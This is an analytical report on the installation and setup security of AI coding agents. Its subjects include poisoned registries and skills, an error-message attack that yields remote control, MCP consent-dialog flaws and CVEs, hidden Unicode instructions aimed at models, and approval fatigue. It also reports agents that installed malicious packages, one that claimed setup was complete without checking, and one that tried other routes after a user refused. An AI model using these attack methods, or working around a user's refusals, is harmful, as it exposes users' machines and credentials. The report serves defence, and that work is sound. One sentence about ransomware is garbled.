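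Opus in Claude Code was the exception and caught every source attack in every run. In the runs where it refused to use the local registry, it had first downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for secrets. A careful engineer would do the same, but the check worked because the code was easy to recognise as malicious. A better disguised package might have passed. In one failed run, Sonnet never opened the package and reported that setup was complete.

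One of the source attacks exploits a legitimate request for a private package that only the company's registry offers. That registry also lists a popular public testing tool under an implausibly high version number. The package manager checks both the company's registry and the public one and takes the higher version, so the agent installs a poisoned tool along with the package the project needs. All five combinations in Claude Code and Copilot CLI avoided this in every run, but Codex CLI and Cursor avoided it in only 5 of 40 runs. Some of the successes may have been lucky, since Bagmar and Saraf found that when agents split the installation into separate commands, they did so to prevent version conflicts, not to guard against an attack.

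No agent refused to install a vulnerable version. The ten packages were all popular, and each had a published vulnerability and a fixed release. Opus could identify many of the flaws, since it named them after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations of model and tool never mentioned them. Warning only after installation is less serious for a vulnerable package than for malware, because the vulnerability does no harm until somebody exploits it, and a developer who reads the warning can still upgrade.

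The package manager's output also affects whether an agent warns the user. In a separate test, Bagmar and Saraf asked Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions in each of three programming ecosystems. The Python and Rust tools printed no warnings, and neither model mentioned any vulnerabilities in those ecosystems. npm prints an advisory after installing, which Opus passed on in all 20 cases and GPT-5.5 in one. Opus's silence about the Python packages is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where it gave warnings in 28 of 30 cases. It may comment less when a user explicitly asks for a version, or some of these vulnerabilities may have been too recent for it to know.

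Vulnerable versions are also much more common than malicious registries. Bagmar and Saraf searched public code on GitHub and found roughly 155,000 repositories that specified recent vulnerable releases of 20 Python packages. They estimated that only one to a few thousand repositories per ecosystem used a truly untrusted registry. Both figures are rough, but Nora's agent will probably encounter vulnerable versions, the less dangerous problem, far more often.

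### Vulnerable versions in real projects

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes that agents and people made in pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project, from 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time (924 of 37,574), compared with 1.64% for people (659 of 40,110). A patched version existed in more than 80% of cases for both groups.

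The agents' choices were also harder to fix. Reaching a patched release required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases, compared with 12.9% of the people's. Overall, the agents' pull requests introduced more vulnerabilities than they fixed (924 versus 826), while people's pull requests fixed 1,975 and introduced 659.

The study was not a controlled comparison, and Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the two groups were doing similar work. Their counts suggest the work differed, since people added or updated about six packages per pull request and agents about one. If people did more of the routine upgrading, they would naturally fix more vulnerabilities. The gap also disappears for the most serious flaws, since agents introduced 290 critical vulnerabilities and people 305. The study is good evidence that agents choose vulnerable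 versions in practice, but weaker evidence that a person would have done better at the same task.

### Suggestions in error messages

Every combination refused to install a package recommended in an error message. The agents noticed that neither the README nor the dependency file mentioned the package, and that the project already contained the supposedly missing module. They treated the message as less trustworthy than the project's documents.

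Agents can still be attacked through error messages. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), a report for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, demonstrated such an attack on Claude Code. The package would not start until the user had run a setup step, which the error message named. Claude Code ran that step. A script then fetched a command from a record that the attacker controlled, and the command gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

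The two results are compatible because Hall and Engelbrecht's project documentation described the same setup step, so the error message only repeated what the agent had already read in a place it trusted. Hall and Engelbrecht report a single demonstration without a success rate, which shows that the attack can work but not how often. The agent did not check what the script would fetch, which did not appear anywhere in the project. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users the contents of any script that a setup command runs and anything the script downloads.

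### The same model in two harnesses

Opus caught the untrusted local registry in all 10 of its Claude Code runs. To test whether the model or the harness was responsible, Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus an identical copy of the project in Copilot CLI, where it caught the attack in 9 of 30 runs.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split if the harness made no difference. There were 40 runs in total, and the agent caught the attack in 19 of them. If the harness were irrelevant, every way of distributing those 19 successes among the 40 runs would be equally likely. There are C(40,19) ways to do this, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the actual result, all 10 Claude Code runs were successes, so the other 9 came from the 30 Copilot runs. That can happen in C(30,9) ways, which gives

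p = C(30,9) / C(40,19) = 14,307,150 / 131,282,408,400 ≈ 0.00011

The observed result favours Claude Code as strongly as possible, so the one-sided p-value is just the probability of that result. The two-sided test gives the same p-value because it counts only outcomes at least as unlikely as the observed one. The opposite extreme, with no successes in Claude Code, is more likely than that, with a probability of about 0.0004, so it isn't counted.

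The harness almost certainly made a difference, even though an experiment with many scenarios can produce some striking differences by chance. Two models ran in both harnesses and the table has thirteen rows, so there were 26 possible comparisons of this kind. Multiplying the probability by 26 to account for them still gives only about 0.003.

It is less clear which part of the harness was responsible. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause for approval before it runs a command, which they think gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. But nobody was there to approve commands during these runs. The two harnesses also give the model different standing instructions, and the experiment did not vary those instructions separately. The explanation may be right, but the experiment supports only the broader claim that changing the harness changed the result.

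The advantage also reversed when the untrusted registry was at an outside web address. Sonnet caught it in 10 of 10 runs in Copilot CLI and in none of 10 in Claude Code (two-sided p = 2 / C(20,10), or about 0.00001). Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to security guidance in Copilot CLI's standing instructions, which seems to make the model wary of unfamiliar domains but not of local addresses.

Claude Code was ahead again on the build file that redirects the package manager, which Sonnet caught in all 10 runs there and in none in Copilot CLI. But on altered separators and misspellings that had a cover story, Sonnet did better in Copilot CLI, with 55 of 60 compared with 37 of 60 in Claude Code. Nora therefore can't use these results to pick a safe harness, because she would need to know which attack was coming.

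### Security prompts and checks before installation

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Bagmar and Saraf tried three increasingly specific security instructions on the three Codex models, with 15 runs at each level. The models never caught the hidden registry without an instruction, but caught it in 33%, 87% and 93% of runs as the instructions became more specific. None of the instructions helped the models catch a vulnerable version, because they told the agent to check names and sources but not versions. When a different instruction told Sonnet to check versions against known vulnerabilities, its score rose from 2 to 10 out of 10.

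The improvement from the mildest instruction may not be real. In the main experiment, the same three models caught the hidden registry in 9 of 30 runs (30%) without any security instruction, close to the 33% they reached with the mildest one. The gains from the two more specific instructions are far larger and more likely to be real.

In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all 10 runs, then identified the problem in all 10 when the user casually asked for a quick security review. So the model could recognise the danger but did not look for it during setup. If the package stole credentials on installation, the review would come too late.

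Bagmar and Saraf's preferred remedy is a hook for Claude Code that examines each installation command before it runs. It checks whether the package has a name suspiciously close to a popular one, exists on PyPI, is less than thirty days old, and comes from a trusted source. It also looks for registries hidden in dependency lists, redirected configuration, and versions with known vulnerabilities. If any check fails, the hook blocks the command and gives the agent the reason.

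The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios tested. It missed the one with the error message, because the package the message recommends exists on PyPI and looks normal. All the models caught that scenario but missed the vulnerable versions, which the hook finds by looking them up in a public database. It therefore makes sense to use both the hook and the model's own judgment.

Bagmar and Saraf also ran the name and source checks on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages and got 5 false alarms, each for a package whose name is one letter away from another's. This is encouraging, but the count leaves out false alarms from the age and vulnerability checks. The result also may not hold for companies with private registries. The hook initially accepts only PyPI's own addresses, so it would presumably flag a company's registry until someone added it to the list.

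The score of 10 out of 11 is also flattering because, as Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge, they designed the hook for these attacks. The test shows that the hook works as intended, but not how it would cope with an attacker who had studied it. The hook also ignores any command that is not a standard Python installation, so it would not have stopped the setup script in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration.

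An agent can also choose a version by writing it into a project file. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that blocks outdated packages before they enter the file. This covers cases that Bagmar and Saraf's hook would miss, such as automated build files that contain no installation command. Other tools intercept the installation command and block packages listed in a malware database, which helps only after somebody has reported the package. Blocking old versions conflicts with the cooldown that PyPI recommends, which holds back new ones. A team that uses both would have to allow versions that are slightly out of date.

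### Instructions in skills and vendor documentation

An agent may trust other documents besides a project's README. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, put malicious code in the examples and templates that come with skills. An agent that loads such a skill may copy an example into its work and run it, even though the skill contains no instruction to do anything harmful. The researchers used a model to expand 81 handwritten skills into 1,070 and tested all of them on eight combinations of harness and model.

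Agents reproduced the malicious code in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the combination. Both Qu and colleagues and Bagmar and Saraf contrast this with a 0% success rate for openly stated malicious instructions. That comparison is misleading because the 0% covers only code that Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, while the higher figures include code that an agent wrote but didn't run. Sonnet in Claude Code ran the code from the poisoned examples in 25 of 1,070 cases, or 2.3%, so the fair comparison is between 0% and 2.3%. By that measure, hiding the code in documentation still helped the attacker.

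The lowest figure, 11.6%, was for Codex with GPT-5.4, and it is low partly because 61% of those runs ended in technical errors, which count as neither success nor refusal. Among the runs that worked, the rate was about 30%.

Only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models in Claude Code to run its code. That skill changed the settings that tell the package manager where to look for packages, and the models treated the change as routine preparation. This closely fits Bagmar and Saraf's finding about sources. Such a change could do more harm than a single bad package because later installations would use the same settings.

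Qu and colleagues also found that the harness matters. With the model GLM-4.7, the share of skills whose malicious code ran was 2.4% in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that relied on the model to refuse. Sonnet's overall rate also rose, from 2.3% in Claude Code to 10.7% in OpenHands, so the harness seems to have protected it too. The researchers nonetheless conclude that a model with strong safety training hardly needs the harness's protection, because only 5 skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. Their comparison was not designed as a controlled test of the harness, as Bagmar and Saraf's swap was.

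A scanner that examined the skills without running them flagged 90.7%. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model. Every test began with the poisoned skill already loaded, so these figures don't include the chance that a user would find and install it.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory involves documentation that nobody had attacked. Some companies publish text files that explain their products to AI agents. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up found 8,265 of these files on the websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Of these, 120 mentioned a package or domain name that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists renamed packages, copying mistakes and AI-written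 documentation among the possible causes.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and a few dozen more installations followed. Records of the programs that started the installations showed that Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes were involved. Nobody knows how many agents read the same files and declined, so the study gives no failure rate. But it shows that the install gap exists in real companies, where an attacker could have exploited it by registering a name. Bagmar and Saraf's hook might have helped for the first thirty days, while its age check still applied.

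### Newer models

Bagmar and Saraf collected their data in June 2026, and all of the models they tested now have successors. No one appears to have published a repeat of the twelve scenarios on newer models. The closest follow-up, *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), uses their outcome categories but tests whether assistants respond to signs that a package is trustworthy, and it focuses on research software.

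*SCARVA* (2026) tests newer models, including the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, but on analysing software supply chains, not on installing anything. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real problems a model finds and the share of harmless cases it clears, so guessing would score 0.5. Working alone, the models scored between 0.556 (Claude Opus 5.5) and 0.667 (Qwen 3.8). *SCARVA*'s explanation is that training rewards models for finding bugs, while the right answer in this kind of analysis is often that nothing is wrong.

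This suggests that newer models may raise too many alarms when asked to look for problems. By contrast, the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment gave no false warnings on a small set of harmless projects but installed every vulnerable version.

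## What people approve when they trust a folder or add a tool server

The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment installed packages with nobody there to ask. Most harnesses pause for a person's approval at two other points in setup: when someone opens an unfamiliar project and when someone adds an MCP server from a link. Nora saw the project prompt on her first afternoon, and would have seen the server prompt if she had added her issue tracker through a link on its website.

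These approvals matter more than they seem to, because the user may not be asked for another. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 32 have no approval step for ordinary tool calls by default. Seven prompt the user first, including VS Code and Gemini CLI. Codex CLI prompts for some tools, depending on their labels, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. If Nora used one of the 32 with its default settings, adding the server would be her only chance to refuse anything its tools did.

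### Four conditions of informed consent

A person gives informed consent to an installation if four things are true:

1. They see what will run, including any settings that change what it does.
2. They understand what effect it will have.
3. They can refuse, and refusing prevents the effect.
4. Nothing takes effect before they answer.

A click on "yes" shows only that somebody clicked. The fourth condition depends only on the software, so a researcher can test it without users. The second depends partly on the reader, which makes it the hardest to meet and to measure. Each condition has failed in public cases, and some of the dialogs in those cases met the other conditions reasonably well.

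### SEP-1024 and one-click installation

Some websites offer a link that adds an MCP server to the user's harness. The link contains the whole configuration, which for a local server includes a command for the harness to run on the user's machine. If the harness runs the command immediately, the link can start any program its author chooses.

The protocol's specification had no rules for installing local servers when Delimarsky (2025) proposed some in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (SEP-1024) on 22 July 2025. The proposal is now final. Delimarsky warned that clients could run the command embedded in an install link without showing it, while people were growing used to running anything labelled "MCP server". Attackers could spread such links through documentation, code repositories or social media.

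SEP-1024 requires a client with one-click installation to display a dialog before it runs any command to install or configure a local server. The dialog must show the exact command, untruncated and with all its arguments, and clearly warn of possible danger. The client may proceed only if the user approves through a deliberate action, such as clicking a button, and the user must be able to cancel. The ban on truncation matters because a long command can start with a familiar program and end with something harmful.

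These rules directly address seeing, refusing and timing, but for understanding they offer only the general warning. Delimarsky concedes that three risks remain: users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, a skilled attacker may write one that looks legitimate, and a client may implement the dialog incorrectly. The suggested remedies are clear wording, more research and awareness, and extra layers such as sandboxes and signatures, but the proposal requires none of them. It also covers only new installations, so nobody has to review existing servers.

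den.dev's *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt*, a post on Delimarsky's own site, is blunter. It recalls that Windows has had signed software since the 1990s and that people click through the warnings anyway. It praises VS Code's new install dialog but expects sandboxing to be "the biggest win".

The current security guidance for the Model Context Protocol keeps SEP-1024's requirements almost unchanged. It is slightly more specific about the warning, which must identify the operation as executing code on the user's system. It also recommends that clients highlight risky patterns in a command, warn when the command touches sensitive places such as login keys, and explain that the server will have the same privileges as the client. Clients should also run the server in a sandbox with minimal access, which the user can explicitly widen.

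The recommendations are better than the requirements because they would help a user who doesn't understand the command and limit the damage if that user approves it anyway. But a client can ignore all of them and still comply. Both documents also require the dialog only for one-click installation, although a server can arrive in the files of a project that somebody copies. They require the dialog to show the command with its arguments and parameters, but omit other settings that affect what the command does.

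Nora also can't tell from an accurate command who wrote the server. The Model Context Protocol site lists working out how a client can confirm a server's identity before using it as part of its Security Interest Group's scope.

### Dialogs that left out part of what would run

SEP-1024 names VS Code and Cursor as products that already had consent dialogs. Both dialogs turned out to have serious omissions.

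Cursor's dialog displayed the program but not its arguments, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-54133*, an entry in a vulnerability database. The name of a general-purpose program reveals very little, because the arguments determine what it does. Even a user who read the dialog carefully would have approved a command without seeing most of it. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, but the problem seems to have continued in another form. Utevsky's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (July 2026) reported that the dialog still did not reliably show the command, that Cursor had closed the vulnerability report as a duplicate, and that the current build at the time was vulnerable.

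VS Code's omission is more instructive because the dialog showed the correct command. *Envade* (Luz, 2026), a disclosure by the firm Oasis Security, found that the dialog displayed five fields of a server's configuration and saved five more without showing them. The hidden fields included environment variables, some of which can make a program load other code before its own. An attacker could therefore offer a link to a genuine, well-known server, with the right package, command and arguments, and still run their own code when the server started.

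This dialog arguably satisfied the wording of SEP-1024, since it displayed the command and its arguments. But nothing compared the fields on the screen with the fields VS Code was about to save.

The same gap allowed a second attack through hidden headers, which are extra information sent with each network request. An attacker could put their own login credentials there, and the server would work inside the attacker's account. Nora would see her agent filing tickets as usual, but their contents would go to the attacker.

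Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-41613, in VS Code 1.119.1, whose dialog shows the environment variables, any file that supplies them, and the headers. Luz doesn't mention whether the dialog now shows the other two hidden fields, for the working folder and development options. Cursor already showed environment variables in its preview and warned about configurations from outside sources.

The tool descriptions a user sees on an approval screen can also differ from those the client passes to the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026) showed that nothing in the protocol requires the two versions to match. Some characters are invisible on ordinary displays but still reach the model.

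Rashidi tested eight ways of planting instructions in the content a tool server supplies. The instructions reached the model in all eight cases, got past a simple text filter in four, and were also invisible to a human reviewer in one. The results were identical with three independently written server libraries, which suggests the weakness is in the protocol rather than in one product. The tests measured whether the instructions reached the model, not whether a model would obey them. The remedy is for the client to show the user exactly what it will pass to the model, with a visible mark for anything that would not display.

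### What a folder-trust dialog explains

An install dialog covers one server, while a folder-trust dialog covers a whole project. The project may contain hooks, servers and permission rules, and the dialog often shows none of them.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from Check Point Research, describes three flaws in Claude Code. To test the first, the researchers added a hook to a project's settings that would open the calculator at the start of a session. According to its dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that another prompt would follow, as it did for ordinary commands. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they agreed to proceed.

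The hook correctly waited for an answer, but the prompt's wording was at fault because it would have led a careful reader to expect a second chance to refuse. Anthropic responded with a stronger warning in August 2025.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) compares the dialogs of four command-line agents. Claude Code's earlier dialog warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and let the user trust the folder with MCP disabled. From version 2.1, the user saw only a general question about whether they had created the project or trusted it. The table shows the comparison as of spring 2026, when Adversa AI tested Claude Code version 2.1.129.

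| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

All four could start a project's own servers as soon as the user agreed, so pressing Enter once was enough to run a stranger's program. Gemini CLI at least gave cautious users something to inspect.

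Anthropic declined the report, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's entire configuration, so a server that starts afterwards is working as designed. Adversa AI doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to define consent this way, but objects that the dialog doesn't show people what they are agreeing to.

Adversa AI is right on this narrower point, because a person whose consent covers the entire configuration needs a way to see what it contains. Claude Code also treated a comparable setting much more strictly. When a project's settings would have turned off permission prompts, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with "no" preselected. It showed no such warning for settings that started the project's own servers, although those servers ran without any decision by the model.

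The new dialog also made refusing harder. Previously, someone who wanted to work on the code but was unsure about its servers could trust the folder and decline the servers. The new dialog removed that option, so they had to trust everything or not use the agent in that folder. A developer with a deadline will usually trust everything.

On automated build systems, Claude Code runs without a terminal, so the dialog never appears and there may be nobody to refuse. Adversa AI demonstrated that a server defined in a proposed code change would start when the build system ran Claude Code on that change. There was no check that somebody with authority over the build system had approved any configuration that came with the change.

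Even an explicit refusal may restrict an agent less than the user expects. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. This happened during a task, but the same problem could arise at setup if an agent that isn't allowed to install one package looks for another.

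### Settings that took effect before anyone agreed

The other two flaws that Donenfeld and Vanunu found broke the fourth condition. Claude Code acted on a project's settings while the trust dialog was still open, so even a user who would have refused was exposed.

In CVE-2025-59536, a project could define MCP servers and also mark them as approved, so that teammates didn't each have to approve them. An attacker who controlled the project could write both entries. Claude Code then started the server before the user had time to read the dialog, and in the demonstration a calculator appeared on top of the dialog.

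CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key. A malicious project could redirect Claude Code's model requests to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user answered the dialog.

The table gives the dates for all three flaws.

| Flaw | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Advisory or CVE published | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks with no clear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | Stronger warning in the dialog |
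| CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | Servers cannot start before approval |
| CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | No requests before the user confirms trust |

Check Point published the full account on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed everything in it. It contains demonstrations and no known victims.

Adversa AI says the two CVEs were fixed in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. It describes the second fix differently, saying that Anthropic stopped project files from changing the address at all. A block like that would still protect the key after someone trusts a malicious folder, whereas a delay protects it only until they click "yes". Anthropic may have done both.

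Both flaws arose because Claude Code used a folder's files to decide what it could do before anyone had trusted the folder. Adversa AI counts another case from March 2026, CVE-2026-33068, in which a project's settings could skip the trust dialog, and criticises Anthropic for fixing one setting at a time. That criticism seems fair, because a general rule that nothing in an untrusted folder takes effect would have covered all three CVEs.

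### Joshi's rules for folder trust

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, November 2026) states such a rule. Joshi built a private desktop harness called Crewroom and wrote down 30 design decisions, each with rules that a developer can test. Joshi tags each rule "Tested" if a test for it existed in Crewroom and passed, "Believed" if it rests on reasoning or partial tests, and "Open" if it is unresolved or turned out to be false in Crewroom.

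| Rule | Tag |
|---|---|
| Nothing that a folder's files declare runs or grants rights before the person trusts the folder | Tested |
| Project settings that widen permissions take effect only after trust | Tested |
| Add-ons can receive rights only from folders that belong to the person or the harness | Tested |
| Those rights count only in work that a person started and is present for | Believed |
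| Allow rules imported from another tool never run a command without asking | Tested |
| An approval request shows the harness's own reason before the model's description | Tested |
| The harness never answers an approval request by itself | Tested |
| Stopping the work withdraws any open request | Tested |
| The harness applies prohibitions before it consults hooks, automatic checks or the user | Open |

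Joshi later applied a checklist based on these rules to Crewroom. Crewroom passed the item on folder trust because a server declared in the project did not start before the folder was trusted, though the run didn't test every part of that item. The run also couldn't test the rules on approval requests, because nobody was present to receive one. Crewroom failed the item that includes the order of prohibitions.

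These results are modest evidence because one person wrote the rules, built the harness and scored it, no outsider reviewed the work, and the tests are not public. The rules are more useful as a list of things to check elsewhere. The rule in the first row would have prevented both CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. Another of Joshi's rules, tagged "Believed", is that when nobody is watching, the harness must refuse anything that would need approval. Adversa AI found the opposite behavior on automated build systems. Joshi also recommends showing hidden characters as codes, which would help with the mismatch Rashidi described.

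### How often people read and refuse

Even a dialog that shows everything at the right moment depends on someone reading it. No one appears to have published how often people refuse folder-trust or server-install dialogs in real use, so the evidence comes from small studies of related choices and from prompts shown during tasks.

The closest study is *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), which asked 20 people, mostly researchers and developers, to choose MCP servers for a travel-planning agent. Four of the 13 servers on offer were malicious. Participants picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious one.

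That 75% sounds alarming, but random choice would give about the same figure. The chance that three servers picked at random include at least one of the four bad ones is

1 − C(9,3) / C(13,3) = 1 − 84/286 ≈ 71%

and with four picks it rises to 82%. The calculation is only a rough guide because the task made some servers more relevant than others. It suggests that participants took no notice of the danger, which is unsurprising since nobody had told them about it.

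The next task provides stronger evidence. The researchers told participants that four servers were malicious and asked them to identify those servers. One person found all four and eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, slightly below the 1.23 expected from naming four at random, although they may have named fewer than four. Most had looked at the source code, which shows more than an install dialog does. So even people looking for a threat they know exists may not understand what a server will do.

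People also admit that they don't read prompts carefully. In the same study, 9 of the 20 said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The two studies agree, but self-reports from such small groups can't give a reliable rate for all users.

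Anthropic has far more data, though only on prompts during tasks. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. High approval doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. The later article provides better evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it.

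About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, and about 5% refused it after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. Fatigue is often given as the main explanation for careless approvals, and it implies that a rare dialog at setup should be more effective than a frequent one during work. But making setup dialogs rare would not be enough to make people read them, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on.

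The test may overstate the effect for two reasons. The testers worked in a special environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than Nora would be on her laptop. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the gap is so wide that neither reason is likely to explain all of it.

Permission prompts during tasks also lead people to change their setup. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with these prompts bypassed or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against taking this behaviour as a sign of trust, since repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

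The content of the prompt also seems to matter. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people do object to proposals they can understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it found.

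*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. These problems sometimes overlapped: in 80 incidents the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The reports can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

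The same limit applies to SEP-1024. The exact command to start a local MCP server usually names a package but doesn't show what the package does, so Nora could read the whole command and still not know what she was installing.

### Whether dialogs mainly shift blame to users

If most people don't read these dialogs and couldn't judge the contents if they did, one might suspect that the dialogs exist to protect vendors by letting them say, when something goes wrong, that the user agreed.

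When Adversa AI complained about what a user's "yes" covered, Anthropic answered that the user had said yes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the five commercial agents it evaluated fall well short of what researchers have proposed, and rely on users in a way that makes them likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. Often the only alternative is an automated reviewer over which users have little or no control. In *Beyond the Protocol*, 80% of participants thought the platforms listing MCP servers should act as gatekeepers, but those platforms' policies did not settle who was liable for a malicious server.

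However, a required dialog also creates obligations for the vendor. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-59536 because a server had started before the user consented. If Anthropic had never promised that Claude Code would wait for consent, people could have considered the same behaviour a feature, as they did silent one-click installation before SEP-1024. Microsoft likewise had to fix VS Code's dialog because people relied on it to be complete.

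A few attentive users can also help the rest. If each of 20 people had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous installation, the chance that at least one would refuse would be 1 − 0.864^20, or about 95%. That person might report it, as thirteen users did in the March attack on LiteLLM. The estimate is optimistic because a well-disguised command would tend to fool everyone. A warning would also come too late for those who had already agreed.

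The objection is therefore strongest against dialogs in which users give broad consent but see little of what they are approving, such as the generic folder-trust prompts in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Blaming users for the contents of a configuration the dialog never displayed is unreasonable. The objection is weaker against a dialog that lists what will start, lets the user decline part of it and keeps everything inactive until the user has chosen.

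Better choices can also help. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that offers limited permissions alongside the usual "allow once" and "always allow". Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with the tool as without it, so at least some "always allow" clicks reflected a lack of good alternatives. The designs in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) needed an average of 0.75 prompts per ordinary task, though the approvers were simulated. The paper stresses that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Approval also does nothing about effects that the prompt leaves out.

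Automated review will probably not replace the setup dialog. Auto mode checks the actions that the model requests, but a project's server can start without such a request as soon as the user trusts the folder. A sandbox would still limit what that server could do, which is why Delimarsky rated sandboxing above consent.

Organisations can take part of the decision away from individual users. They can use Claude Code's managed settings to stop projects on all their machines from approving their own servers. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company has not often seen organisations do this.

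## The privileges an agent receives at setup

When Nora agrees to install a skill, she approves the purpose given in its description. The skill may be able to do much more than that. For any add-on, there are three sets of privileges to compare:

- Needed: the actions its task requires.
- Declared: the actions its author lists or describes.
- Received: the actions it can take once it is running.

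Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should receive only the privileges it needs. Agents on laptops seldom come close to this, because an add-on usually receives all of its user's privileges, regardless of which ones its author declared.

### A note-formatting skill

Suppose Nora installs a skill that tidies the headings in her meeting notes. The skill needs access to one folder. Its author also declares web access so that it can look up spellings, and Nora runs it without a sandbox.

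| Action | Needed | Declared | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the notes folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connect to the network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read Nora's other files | No | No | Yes |
| Change or delete her other files | No | No | Yes |
| Run shell commands | No | No | Yes |

Call the three sets N, D and R. The excess is everything received but not needed:

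R \ N = {network, read other files, change other files, shell commands}

Since N lies inside D and D lies inside R, the excess privileges fall into two groups. The last three rows are in R \ D, and a harness could remove them by limiting the skill to the privileges it declares. Only the network is in D \ N, and removing it requires a person to question why a note formatter needs network access.

The number of actions allowed is a poor measure of risk, because some actions are much more dangerous in combination. A skill that can both read Nora's other files and use the network can send her tax records to a stranger. A shell command can do most of the other things in the table, so an agent with an unrestricted shell can still reach the network even if the harness blocks its web tool.

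*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the gap between the actions a skill declares and those it receives, which are all the actions available to the agent. The open standard for skills doesn't require the declaration to be complete or a harness to enforce it. An author can list the tools a skill may use in an optional field. Claude Code applies that field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. Even an accurate, narrow declaration may therefore not restrict what a skill can do.

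Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what a user approves and what a skill can later do. A single approval covers every action the skill takes in all later sessions, including actions that can't be undone. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran live ransomware through a skill. A is an upper bound for a harness like Nora's, since her permission mode still prompts her before most commands.

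### Why local software inherits the user's access

Desktop operating systems mostly control access to files by user account. When Nora starts Claude Code, it runs under her account, and so does every program it starts, including local MCP servers, hooks and the scripts inside skills. If one of those programs tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether Nora may open it, but doesn't take into account that the program is only supposed to format notes, for example. Phones are stricter, because each app has its own storage and has to request access to data such as contacts or photos.

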